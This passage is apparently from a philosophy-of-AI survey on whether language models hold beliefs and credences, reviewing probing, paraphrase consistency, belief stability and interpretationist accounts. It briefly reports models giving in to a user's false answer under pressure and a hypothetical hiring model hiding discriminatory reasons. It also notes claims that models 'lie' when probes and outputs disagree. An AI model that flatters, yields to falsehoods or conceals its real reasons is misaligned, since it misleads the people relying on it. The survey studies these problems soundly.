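Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that p" from their definition of credence, because these describe the model's confidence as well as agreeing with p. A model should say it is sure only when its credence is high, and nobody could check this if the credence already depended on those words. The definition also does not require the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to one, because they regard that as a standard of rationality, which a believer can fail to meet.

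The formula produces a number for any language model, including models that Hofweber and colleagues think have no beliefs. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict the text badly. Further training that rewards truthful answers may make truth a standard for those states. The number would then measure how strongly the model believes something, if it has beliefs at all.

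Because credence leaves out evasions, a model that evades the question 90 percent of the time, assents 8 percent and dissents 2 percent also has a credence of 0.8, though most people would call it much less confident than a model that always answers. The question also supplies the word "Ribe", so it tests recognition. Models on WikiProfile could sometimes pick out a name that they failed to produce, so a model could have a high credence that Solvang was born in Ribe and still answer "Kolding" when asked to name the town.

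### Whether the numbers measure confidence

Keeling and Street (2024) doubt that such numbers reveal a model's confidence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, they argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally. Many of those researchers want models to be honest about their confidence and recognize that a model could merely imitate a person whose confidence is well judged.

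Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Probes can tell true claims from false ones better than chance, so a model's activations carry information about truth, but the model may not use that information as a belief. If a model had desires that happened to correlate with what is true, a probe could succeed by reading those desires. Even a belief-like state might record only "true" or "false", without a degree of confidence.

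The existing ways of measuring credence have problems. A researcher can ask a model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. But models learn to imitate how people talk, so a reply of "75 percent" may not describe anything inside the model, and random sampling might have produced a different figure. The researcher can instead ask 100 times who directed the film and count the answers. If 95 of them are "David Fincher", the credence is supposedly about 0.95.

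That count depends partly on settings the user controls, such as the temperature T. The program divides every token's score by T before turning the scores into probabilities. If "Ribe" has a probability of 60 percent and "Kolding" 40 percent at T = 1, then "Ribe" has 69 percent at T = 0.5 and 55 percent at T = 2. With greedy decoding, "Ribe" appears every time. Changing the temperature presumably doesn't change what the model believes. Keeling and Street suggest that T = 1, with sampling from the full list of tokens, may be a neutral choice because it reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. But they still see no account of why a count of answers should match a credence.

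They also find it unclear how to get from token probabilities to confidence in a claim. The Minimal Assent Connection gives a definite procedure for this, but having a procedure is not evidence that the number it produces functions as confidence. On the view that Keeling and Street attribute to researchers, credences are real mental states that help cause behavior. A model's credence in Ribe should therefore help explain several things it does, such as how readily it hedges, what it concludes and whether it gives way to a user who disagrees. If the number predicts only the reply to one question, there is little reason to call it confidence.

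### One claim with several probabilities

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model to give two paraphrases similar probabilities, because paraphrases rarely carry exactly the same information. This argument is about the probability of the sentence itself. A model should give "Henrik Solvang's town of birth is what?" a lower probability than "In which town was Henrik Solvang born?", but that does not explain why "Ribe" should be a less likely answer to the first question, since both ask for the same town.

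If the probability of the answer does vary, one option is to average it over the phrasings. The uneven model would then have a credence of 0.598. But this figure, like the score of six in ten, depends on the choice of phrasings. If nine users in ten chose one of the six good phrasings, an average weighted by use would be 0.89, with no change in the model. Such an average helps predict the answer that an unknown user will get, but it is a misleading description of the model's confidence, because the uneven model never gives "Ribe" a probability near 0.6.

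The model would arguably do better to adopt the average. Hofweber and colleagues measure the accuracy of credences with the Brier score, which squares the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one) and adds up the results, so a lower score is better. The squared gap for the uneven model averages 0.39 over the ten phrasings, compared with 0.16 for a model that gave 0.598 every time. If Solvang had not been born in Ribe, the figures would be 0.59 and 0.36, so the single number is more accurate either way. That gives a model that aims at truth a reason to settle on one credence, but it does not show that the uneven model has one.

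Many philosophers hold that a person's confidence can instead be a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8, because nothing in her mind distinguishes a credence of 0.8 from one that differs in the fifteenth decimal place. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to language models in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*. They propose prompts that draw out imprecise probabilities, on the grounds that methods built on single probabilities fail in several settings, including ambiguous questions.

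A range suits a person whose evidence leaves her undecided between several degrees of confidence. The uneven model's range would be 0.01 to 0.99, which suggests that it has almost no view, yet it strongly favors one answer under each phrasing. The range also doesn't show that the high values are more common than the low ones.

The remaining option is that the uneven model has no credence about Solvang's birthplace. This seems the best description if a credence has to be a single state that explains what the model does in different circumstances, because no single number explains both its confident "Ribe" and its confident rejection of "Ribe". A defender of the fragmentation view could instead assign one number to each row of an access table, with 0.99 for questions containing "born" and 0.01 for questions containing "birth", which would predict the answers well if the rows hold for new phrasings.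 The lukewarm model needs only one number, since 0.6 describes its answers under every wording.

### Stability among a model's other beliefs

Dies and colleagues turn Leitgeb's condition into a graded measure. In their example, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, so its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris, although the two look equally strong when tested separately.

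They use a probe to estimate from the model's activations how probable it is that a claim is true, false or neither. The model counts as believing a claim if "true" is the most probable of the three, as disbelieving it if "false" is, and as suspending judgment if "neither" is. Let X be the set of claims in a test set that the model does not disbelieve. The graded stability of a believed claim P is

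γ(P) = (number of claims x in X, other than P, for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims in X other than P).

If Pr(P | x) stays above the threshold t for 150 of 200 other claims x, P's stability is 0.75. To estimate Pr(P | x), the team gives the model the sentence "Given x, P" and applies a second probe. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the claims the model is counted as believing. Since there are three categories, t can be as low as one third, so some of these beliefs might fail an ordinary Lockean test.

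The team tested 12 models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, with 3 to 72 billion weights. The claims were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some were about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates, on which a model should suspend judgment. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with an average stability of 0.88 for the median model, compared with 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines.

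A claim's probability only partly predicted its stability. In the median model, it accounted for 46 percent of the variation in stability among claims about cities, 47 percent among claims about words and 39 percent among claims about medicines. The claims that were more or less stable than their probabilities predicted also tended to be the same across models. This could reflect how the claims relate to one another, or merely the use of the same sentences and the same kind of probe for every model, as Dies and colleagues acknowledge.

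Hofweber and colleagues say that a higher credence makes a belief harder to give up. To see whether stability matters apart from credence, Dies and colleagues paired claims that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each claim was true, and then challenged its answer three times in the manner of a user who disagrees. If u₀ is the probability of the model's original answer before any challenge and u_k is its probability after k challenges, the movement is

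M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3.

The less stable claims moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points across the three subjects. The 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one, and included zero in the other 24. M counts movement in both directions, so a model that became surer of its answer would score as less steady. The results support a weak tendency for stable beliefs to hold up better under challenge, but they are not enough to predict what a model will do with a particular claim.

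The measure also differs from Leitgeb's idea in that it gives equal weight to every claim in X, though most claims about cities have no bearing on one another. Someone who supposes that Surat is in India has no reason to become less sure that Oslo is in Norway. If adding such an unrelated claim lowers the probe's estimate below the threshold, this is probably because the extra words changed the model's activations, not because the model treated the claim as evidence against the fact. γ may therefore partly measure the same sensitivity to surrounding text that makes the model's answers depend on wording.

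Dies and colleagues do not recommend training models to raise the stability score, because a false judgment that resisted all counterevidence would also be highly stable. The scores also depend on how one estimates Pr(P | x). An alternative method ranked the claims in roughly the same order but moved most of the scores closer to 1.

### Neighboring facts

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judge how firmly a model holds a belief by what else it knows about the subject. They start with questions that a model answers correctly every time. When asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights always gave the right answer, Marcelo Viana, but it answered Jacob Palis when the prompt showed other speakers agreeing on that name. The team found 995 questions that the model answered correctly in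 all of 30 attempts. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent after they added misleading material to the prompts.

Their measure, neighbor-consistency belief, combines the answer to the main question with answers to m questions about related facts:

S = p̂₀ × (p̂₁ × p̂₂ × … × p̂_m)^(1/m).

Here p̂₀ is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and the other values are the corresponding shares for the neighboring questions. Suppose a model always names Solvang's birthplace correctly and answers four neighboring questions correctly in 100, 100, 80 and 50 percent of attempts. Its score is the fourth root of 0.4, or about 0.80. If it always got even one neighboring question wrong, its score would be zero.

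The test set contained 2,000 facts that do not change over time, with about eight neighbors each. For each model, Xu and colleagues took the facts it had stated correctly in all 30 attempts and compared the 35 percent with the highest scores to the 35 percent with the lowest. They then added one piece of interference to each prompt. Other speakers in some tests, and a document in others, gave the wrong answer or discussed a plausible wrong candidate. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each model lost.

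| Model | Facts per group | Speakers, high scores | Speakers, low scores | Documents, high scores | Documents, low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 233 | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 250 | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 161 | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 215 | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

Facts with well-known neighbors held up better in every comparison, though all the facts had looked equally secure beforehand. The losses are much smaller than the pilot's fall to 33.8 percent, so much of that fall must have come from the particular interference used there. Accuracy in these tests counts only replies that give an answer, so the Qwen3 Thinking model's frequent abstentions on facts with low scores do not appear as losses.

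The measure that Xu and colleagues call coherence scores answers on whether they are correct, not on whether they agree with each other. A model that consistently placed Solvang's birth, baptism and childhood in Kolding would have coherent false beliefs but score zero. The results therefore show that a fact is firmer when the model also gets related facts right. They don't show whether a coherent set of errors would be equally firm.

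Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B mostly got wrong and trained the model on many rewordings of each fact and its answer. Accuracy on the plain questions rose from 4.8 to 92.4 percent, but accuracy under interference averaged only 30.9 percent. The model could now state the facts when asked plainly, but it did not hold them very firmly. They then trained this version further to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text came before the question. Accuracy under interference rose to 60.6 percent, while accuracy on the plain questions barely changed, at 93.0 percent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore misleading context might also ignore a genuine correction.

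### Correct in two phrasings, then wrong under pressure

Dutta and colleagues test whether a model that still answers a question correctly after rewording also does so under pressure. Their method, Knowledge Answer Divergence, starts with 1,500 questions and keeps only those that a model answers correctly in two phrasings. A simulated user then contradicts the model, confidently asserts a particular wrong answer, repeats it and finally appeals to an authority. The pressure stops as soon as the model explicitly accepts the wrong answer. From that point, the researchers continue the conversation in several separate ways.

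Llama 3.2 3B, a 2024 model, passed the two-phrasing test for 313 questions and then accepted the false answer for 300 of them, or 95.8 percent. When the team asked those 300 questions again in the same conversation, the model answered 24 correctly. In a new conversation, it answered 267 correctly, or 89.0 percent.

The gap between 8 and 89 percent does not measure the effect of the conversation alone, because the final questions were worded differently. The fresh version also told the model to answer independently from its own knowledge. A later control kept the final question the same and changed only the preceding conversation. It used 46 cases in which Llama had accepted a false answer, taken from a separate run on 300 preselected questions. Llama was correct in 16 of them after the full conversation and in 42 after a history containing only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment.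 The earlier conversation therefore makes a large difference, at least for Llama. The corresponding differences for Qwen and DeepSeek were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The model's recovery in a fresh conversation is unsurprising. Talking to a model does not change its weights, and the team used deterministic decoding, so the original question on its own should have produced the original correct answer again. The 33 failures are more informative. Llama answered those questions correctly in two phrasings but missed them in a third, even though no hostile user was involved. Some of these may be grading errors, since the strict grader rejected three correct answers from another model for being full sentences. The rest suggest that even two correct answers are only modest evidence that a model will answer the next phrasing correctly.

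Models also differed in what they did after accepting a false answer. A 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model accepted it in 62 of 67 cases, almost as often as Llama, but gave the correct answer in all 62 when asked again in the same conversation. This resembles a person who says "Fine, Kolding, then" to end an argument but may not have changed her mind. Llama's behavior is closer to a real change of view that lasts only as long as the conversation. How often a model gives in therefore cannot by itself measure how firmly it believes something.

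Agreement across phrasings is good evidence that a model can produce a fact when nobody is arguing with it. It does not prove that the model believes the fact firmly, because the facts Llama abandoned had all passed the paraphrase test. Failing that test would not prove that a belief is weak, either. The uneven model says "Ribe" under only six phrasings, but once it has given that answer, it keeps it however much anyone insists otherwise.

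How firmly a model holds a belief also depends on how the user words the challenge. Dutta and colleagues wrote twelve other versions of the challenge and compared them with a standard contradiction. On the 37 questions for which Llama qualified, it accepted the false answer 22.3 percentage points less often on average under the new versions. Qwen 3.5 4B's acceptance rate ranged from 22.2 points below its standard rate to 8.3 points above it, depending on the version. Testing how firmly a model holds a fact therefore requires varying the challenges as well as the questions.

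## Proposed standards for belief in language models

A tester who questions a model sees only its replies, and very different processes inside the model can produce the same replies. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose looking in the model's activations for an internal representation of truth. By this they mean a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses when it computes its output. They set four standards for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. They set no threshold, and they accept that models may have nothing that comes close to meeting the standards.

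### Why look inside

Decision theorists usually infer what people believe from what they choose. A historian who would rather win a dollar if Solvang came from Ribe than if he came from Kolding evidently thinks Ribe is more likely. To learn how confident she is, an experimenter can pay her according to the Brier score. If she announces a probability of x, she gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real confidence is 0.7, she would earn 79 cents on average by announcing 0.7 but only 75 cents by announcing 0.9, so she does best by announcing her real confidence.

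Researchers can offer a model the same deal, but it can't receive the money and may not care about it. Models also act almost entirely by producing text, so researchers have less behavior to interpret than they would with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein think access to a model's internals makes up for this. Researchers can read every activation, change one and see the effect on the output, and run each test without any influence from the previous one.

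Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system achieves it. Natural selection favored reproduction, yet humans track the truth, at least on some subjects. Tracking the truth could similarly help a model predict text.

They also want to read beliefs for a practical reason. A company might use a model to interview job applicants, and the model might reject people because of their race or gender while giving respectable reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) study a similar gap through models' behavior. They have models choose between two profiles with graded attributes, and compare the attribute a model names as most important with what drives its choices.

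### Accuracy and charity

A representation is accurate if the readings a probe takes from it are mostly true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. The standard exists because models perform many tasks well, and true beliefs would help explain how. If a representation were often wrong without this affecting the model's performance, calling it a belief would explain nothing.

The accuracy standard is closely related to the principle of charity, which the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis applied to interpreting other people. Someone trying to understand speakers of an unknown language has to assume that they are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, because otherwise she can't connect their words to anything. She doesn't have to assume that they are right about monetary policy. Similarly, a model can be wrong about an obscure engineer and still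 meet the standard, as long as it is accurate on well-settled matters.

On Lewis's version of charity, an interpreter should also attribute the errors that anyone with the same evidence would have made. Herrmann and Levinstein considered a similar standard, requiring beliefs only to be reasonable, which would be fairer to a model whose developers had filled its training text with falsehoods. They chose to require accuracy instead because it is hard to know which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the good text on the internet, and because true beliefs explain success better than reasonable ones.

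Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on questions whose answers they know, which excludes disputed questions such as whether humans have free will. Even on settled questions, most of the true sentences in a test set will also be easy to verify online and widely believed in Western countries, so a probe that detected either of those properties would score as well as one that detected truth.

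Probes meant to read beliefs directly from a model's internal states have failed in this way on negated sentences. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* explains that researchers hoped this approach would help them deal with models' confident falsehoods. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" as true or false with high accuracy, but none of their sentences contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes did no better after some training on other negated sentences.

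If half the sentences in a test are negated, a probe that ignored the word "not" would score in that range. It would give each negated sentence the same label as its affirmative counterpart, so if it labeled 80 percent of the affirmative sentences correctly, it would label 20 percent of the negated ones correctly, or 50 percent overall. The original probes may have been detecting something like how well the words in a sentence go together.

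### Coherence

Coherence requires a representation to satisfy the usual consistency conditions for belief, at least approximately. If it marks claims as true or false, the marks should not contradict each other. If it assigns degrees of belief, they should follow the laws of probability, so that the degrees for a claim and its negation add up to one. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be rich, meaning that a probe that can read it for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" can also read it for the two sentences joined by "and".

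They extend the standard beyond logical equivalents to paraphrases, writing that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning "should not change the belief we extract." For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, so they should get the same reading.

One reason to require coherence is that theories of rational belief treat a person's degrees of belief as a connected system that obeys the laws of probability. Another is that a good instrument gives the same result when someone measures the same thing in slightly different ways. Coherence also lets an interpreter treat the model as having roughly one view of the world. If a model's representation strongly supported "Seven is larger than two" but not "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", nobody could say what it believed about the two numbers. Davidson went further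 and held that states that do not cohere with others are not beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence, since people don't have it either. Dies and colleagues found that the probabilities they measured in models usually needed only modest adjustment to become fully coherent. They recommend measuring how far a model departs from coherence, although their tests covered only a few carefully controlled subjects.

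Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd, so a model's probabilities for the two should add up to one. In 2022, Burns and colleagues used a version of this requirement to build probes that look for beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes, like Azaria and Mitchell's, gave unreliable readings on sentences rephrased with negations.

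They argue that the method fails because many properties other than truth also satisfy coherence. Suppose a novel about Solvang has him born in Kolding, and a probe detects whether a sentence is true in the novel. It gives "Solvang was born in Kolding" a high score, the negation a low score, and every paraphrase the same score as the original. These scores are perfectly coherent, but they don't reveal where the model takes the real Solvang to have been born. Herrmann and Levinstein give the more realistic example of a probe that detects what most Westerners believe.

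### Uniformity and use

A representation is uniform if researchers can decode it the same way for every subject. In the simplest case, truth corresponds to one direction in the space of a model's activations, and the further a sentence's activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the sentence as true. Researchers could then train a probe on facts about cities and apply it to claims about job applicants whose truth they don't know. To test for uniformity, they train a probe on some subjects and try it on others.

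Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is pragmatic. A model might track truth differently for each subject, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found different directions of truth for affirmative and negated statements about cities, which counts weakly against both uniformity and coherence. But their probes worked better at later layers for logically more complex sentences, perhaps because the model evaluates "A" and "B" separately before it evaluates "A and B". If researchers could predict which layer to read for each sentence, they might find that the representation is uniform.

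Use requires the model to draw on the representation as it would draw on a belief. Researchers test this by altering the model's activations. For example, they might ask it whether "Paris is in France" is true, shift its activations toward falsity, and check whether the probability of "True" falls. If interventions like this systematically make the model's answers worse, it was probably using the representation.

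*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applies a more demanding test by examining whether models take back answers they have just given. Models tended to retract answers they internally represented as incorrect and stand by those they represented as correct, even when the representation was mistaken. Steering a model toward "correct" suppressed retraction. Steering it toward "incorrect" strongly promoted retraction and made the model more likely to generate further information, such as a person's birthplace, before deciding. A state that affects both checking and retraction functions more like a belief than one that only switches "True" to "False".

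Researchers have no comprehensive test for whether a model uses a belief, because the effect of a belief depends on what else is going on in the model. If they edit a model's representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, they can predict that "is" will become more likely than "are" as the next word. The effect of a belief is harder to predict, since an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but write different things.

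A representation can meet the standard of uniformity or use without being a belief, so neither is enough without the other standards. For example, a representation of how familiar a sentence sounds might work for every subject, and the representation of "People" as plural clearly affects the model's output.

### Applying the standards to the ten phrasings

The four standards apply to an internal representation, so the ten replies about Solvang can't show whether the model meets them. A truth probe also can't be applied to a question alone, because questions are neither true nor false. A tester could add "Ribe" or "Kolding" to each question as a proposed answer and apply the probe there. This is better than turning the question into a statement, such as "Henrik Solvang's town of birth is Ribe", which would change the wording under test. Gekhman and colleagues scored candidate answers to the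 Volvo question in a similar way. A high reading for "Ribe" would show only that the model recognizes the answer.

| Standard | What the tester does | What would count against belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reads proposed answers to many well-settled questions | Many readings are false |
| Coherence | Reads "Ribe" after all ten questions, and "not Ribe" as well | Readings differ across phrasings, or support both answers |
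| Uniformity | Uses the same probe for birthplaces, capitals and sums | The probe works for only one subject |
| Use | Raises and lowers the reading for "Ribe" | The replies don't change |

Two hypothetical models could both give the ten replies in the original table, so we couldn't distinguish them by their score of six correct answers out of ten. In the steady model, the reading for "Ribe" is 0.9 after every question. In the shifting model, it is 0.9 after the six questions it answers correctly and 0.1 after the other four. The steady model does well on coherence but less well on use, because four of its replies don't follow what it represents as true. The shifting model does well on use but badly on coherence.

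### Locating the fault

If the probe gives "Ribe" a low reading after the seventh question, the model's representation may have changed with the wording, or the probe may have misread a representation that stayed the same. A misreading can't explain why the model replied "Kolding", because the probe doesn't affect the reply. But it can make a representation seem absent when the model had it and failed to use it.

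To check the probe, the tester can train a new one on questions about other people that use the seventh wording. If the new probe gives "Ribe" a high reading, the old one was wrong. If several new probes also give it a low reading, the representation has probably changed, though a better probe might still find it. A low reading after the first question, which the model answers correctly, would also suggest that the old probe is faulty.

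To check whether the model can use the representation, the tester can run the first question, copy some of the activations from a middle layer, and insert them while the model processes the seventh question. If the reply changes to "Ribe", the later layers can use the information once they have it. If it stays "Kolding" even though a reliable probe finds strong support for "Ribe" in the copied activations, the later layers are not using that support. The tester must not copy from too late a layer, because **h** alone determines the scores for the next token, and copying it from the first question would make any model begin its reply with "Ribe".

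The three possibilities for the seventh question should give different results.

| Fault | Original probe's reading for "Ribe" | New probe's reading | Reply after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The representation changes with the wording | Low | Low | Ribe |
| The probe misreads a steady representation that the output doesn't use | Low | High | Kolding |
| The probe correctly reads a steady representation that the output doesn't use | High | High | Kolding |

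The other three failures may have different causes, so the tester would have to repeat the procedure for each.

Probes and outputs also disagree in real models. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note that probes tend to be more accurate than outputs, and that some researchers have concluded that models "lie". They question that description because the disagreement can arise in other ways. Lying would be an odd explanation for the Solvang model's answers, because the model would need a reason to answer truthfully when asked where Solvang was "born" but deceptively when asked about his "birth".

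### Testing the standards on real models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four standards to decoder-only models, which generate text by predicting each token from the ones before it. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They also trained probes on single attention heads, which are small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can find a representation of truth only if truth corresponds to a direction in activation space.

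The large models did well on accuracy, with internal states that strongly distinguished true from false claims. They also met the standard of use, since steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. On uniformity, Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes on diverse data and found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. This is a better result than Marks and Tegmark's, and it suggests that a probe may need varied examples to find what different kinds of true sentences have in common.

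Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence across the models, which they measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the claims it scores 0.8 are true. These measurements are indirect evidence about paraphrases, because a probe could be well calibrated overall while scoring the same fact 0.9 in one wording and 0.7 in another. To find out whether a wording-dependent fact has a steady representation, a researcher would also need to compare the probe's scores across paraphrases of that fact.

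The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. On functionalist accounts, a state is a belief because of the role it plays in producing behavior and other states. The results don't similarly support accounts on which belief also requires conscious experience.

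### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. They don't require a particular kind of internal state. In Daniel Dennett's well-known version, an interpreter works out what the system ought to believe given its purposes and information, then predicts that it will act accordingly. David Chalmers has adapted the idea to language models. On his account, a system quasi-believes something if one can interpret its behavior as expressing that belief, whether or not it really believes anything or has any experiences.

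Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that attributing beliefs to a system is useful if its behavior is coherent enough. Beliefs would not help predict a system at one extreme, whose response to one situation reveals nothing about its response to another. People fall somewhere between that extreme and a perfectly rational agent, whose choices all follow from its probabilities and goals.

A clock is predictable but has no beliefs, so predictability is not enough for belief. Wilder argues that an interpreter also needs a standard of what it would be rational to believe and do. Without one, the interpreter can explain any behavior by inventing strange enough beliefs and desires. For example, she could say that the Solvang model believes he came from Ribe but wants to mislead anyone who uses one of four particular wordings. This explanation fits all ten replies, but she could have invented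 it only after seeing them, and she can't use it to predict an eleventh.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single degree of belief can predict a model's answers to many different prompts. Smolin and Wilder studied nine models, including four small or medium-sized open ones from Google and Alibaba and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each task had 500 cases.

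For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked it to choose from a list of likelihoods or probability ranges, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decision prompts formed four groups of three, and each group presented the same choice in three ways. In one group, the three prompts asked the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent, to decide whether to screen when missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm, and to decide whether to take a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. An agent that cares only about the average outcome should say yes to all three whenever it puts the probability above 20 percent.

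Smolin and Wilder represent the model's degree of belief in each case by a hidden number z between 0 and 1. The probability that the model says yes to decision j is

logit Pr(yes_j | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). The numbers α_j and β_j belong to the prompt and stay the same for every patient. They determine the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and how sharply its choices change around that point. The formula for the reported probability makes it vary around z.

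Two models can both be equally likely to say yes or no when z is 0.2 but have different values of β. A model with a β of 3 says yes 8 percent of the time when z is 0.1 and 83 percent when z is 0.3. For a model with a β of 0.5, the figures are 40 and 57 percent, so the belief has little influence on the decision. The stronger models in the study behaved more like the model with the higher β, and their choices came close to following a fixed threshold.

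After estimating these numbers from one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They measured success with a concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the same order as the model's answers. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not improve the predictions.

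Smolin and Wilder tested their formula on new cases with a subject, or a way of presenting the decision, that they had left out when fitting it. The strongest models remained predictable, with predictions accounting for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. For the best models, the numerical probability alone had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. An observer can therefore learn a good deal about a strong model's decisions from the probability it states. These results don't settle Keeling and Street's objection that a stated probability might describe nothing inside the model.

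Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision described in other terms. The strongest models showed little of this framing effect. Smolin and Wilder think that the weaker models can still have degrees of belief, because their answers in each framing rise and fall with the same hidden number. On this view, two seemingly contradictory answers may express the same belief, with a different threshold for each framing.

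### What the sixteen prompts leave open

The prompts ask a model to do different things with one judgment, rather than paraphrasing one question. They are therefore a good test of coherence between beliefs and decisions, but a poor test of whether rewording a question changes the answer. They also concern uncertain judgments with two possible outcomes, and Smolin and Wilder leave multi-step tasks for future work.

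Every prompt about a patient contains that patient's full profile and asks for reasoning before the answer, so a model can work out its judgment anew each time, and its answers will agree if it reasons similarly. A simple calculator that turned the profile into a probability and compared it with the required threshold would pass the test perfectly, though few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. A question about Solvang provides no such evidence, so the model has to retrieve the town from its weights, and strong results on patients don't show that retrieval is equally coherent.

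Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if they could extract a valid answer to all 16 prompts. This rule excluded few cases for most models but 37 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. The exclusions may make that model look more orderly than it is.

A tester could adapt the method by asking the model about hundreds of obscure people, using all ten phrasings for each, and inferring one number per person. If the seventh phrasing made the model do worse on everyone, α for that phrasing would account for the difference, and one number per person could still predict all ten answers well. If the seventh phrasing failed for Solvang but worked for someone equally obscure, while the second phrasing did the reverse, no single number per person could predict both patterns. Answers that depend on wording are therefore compatible with a single belief if each wording has a consistent effect across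 people, but much less so if the effect varies from fact to fact.

Smolin and Wilder also looked at what holds the belief. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning also helped predict answers given after another, but usually less well than they predicted other answers given after the same piece. The models seem to hold partly stable beliefs that change with the text they have just written.

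The tester asked the ten questions about Solvang in ten separate conversations, so an interpretationist could say that the model believes "Ribe" in six of them and "Kolding" in two. No conversation then contains a contradiction. But each belief lasts only as long as its conversation, and the tester wanted to know about the model she will use tomorrow.

### When inside and outside disagree

Suppose the Solvang model is the steady one, with strong internal support for "Ribe" after every question. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, that support is a good candidate for the belief that he came from Ribe, though a weaker one because the model failed to use it four times. Interpretationists would look only at what the model does. If the internal support affected no behavior except the six correct replies, they would have no more reason to attribute the belief to the steady model than to the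 shifting one.

The opposite case is a model that answers "Ribe" to every question and draws the right conclusions from it, although researchers find no consistent representation of truth behind its answers. An interpretationist would say it believes Solvang came from Ribe. Herrmann and Levinstein would say it may have beliefs in some sense but lacks a single belief-like representation, though they allow that better methods might find one. Their standards give less guidance here because they designed those standards to evaluate a representation that researchers have already found. It would be strange to deny that this model believes anything about Solvang only because current probes can't find such a representation.

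Asking the model whether it is sure after it answers "Kolding" could bring the two approaches closer together. If the model switches to "Ribe", and does so less often when researchers suppress its internal support for "Ribe", the representation is guiding its behavior even in a conversation that began with an error. Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as evidence of use, and an interpretationist would have another behavior that the belief in Ribe predicts. If the model repeats "Kolding" however often the user asks, the internal support has little of the effect that a belief would have in that conversation.

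## Knowledge as reliably true belief

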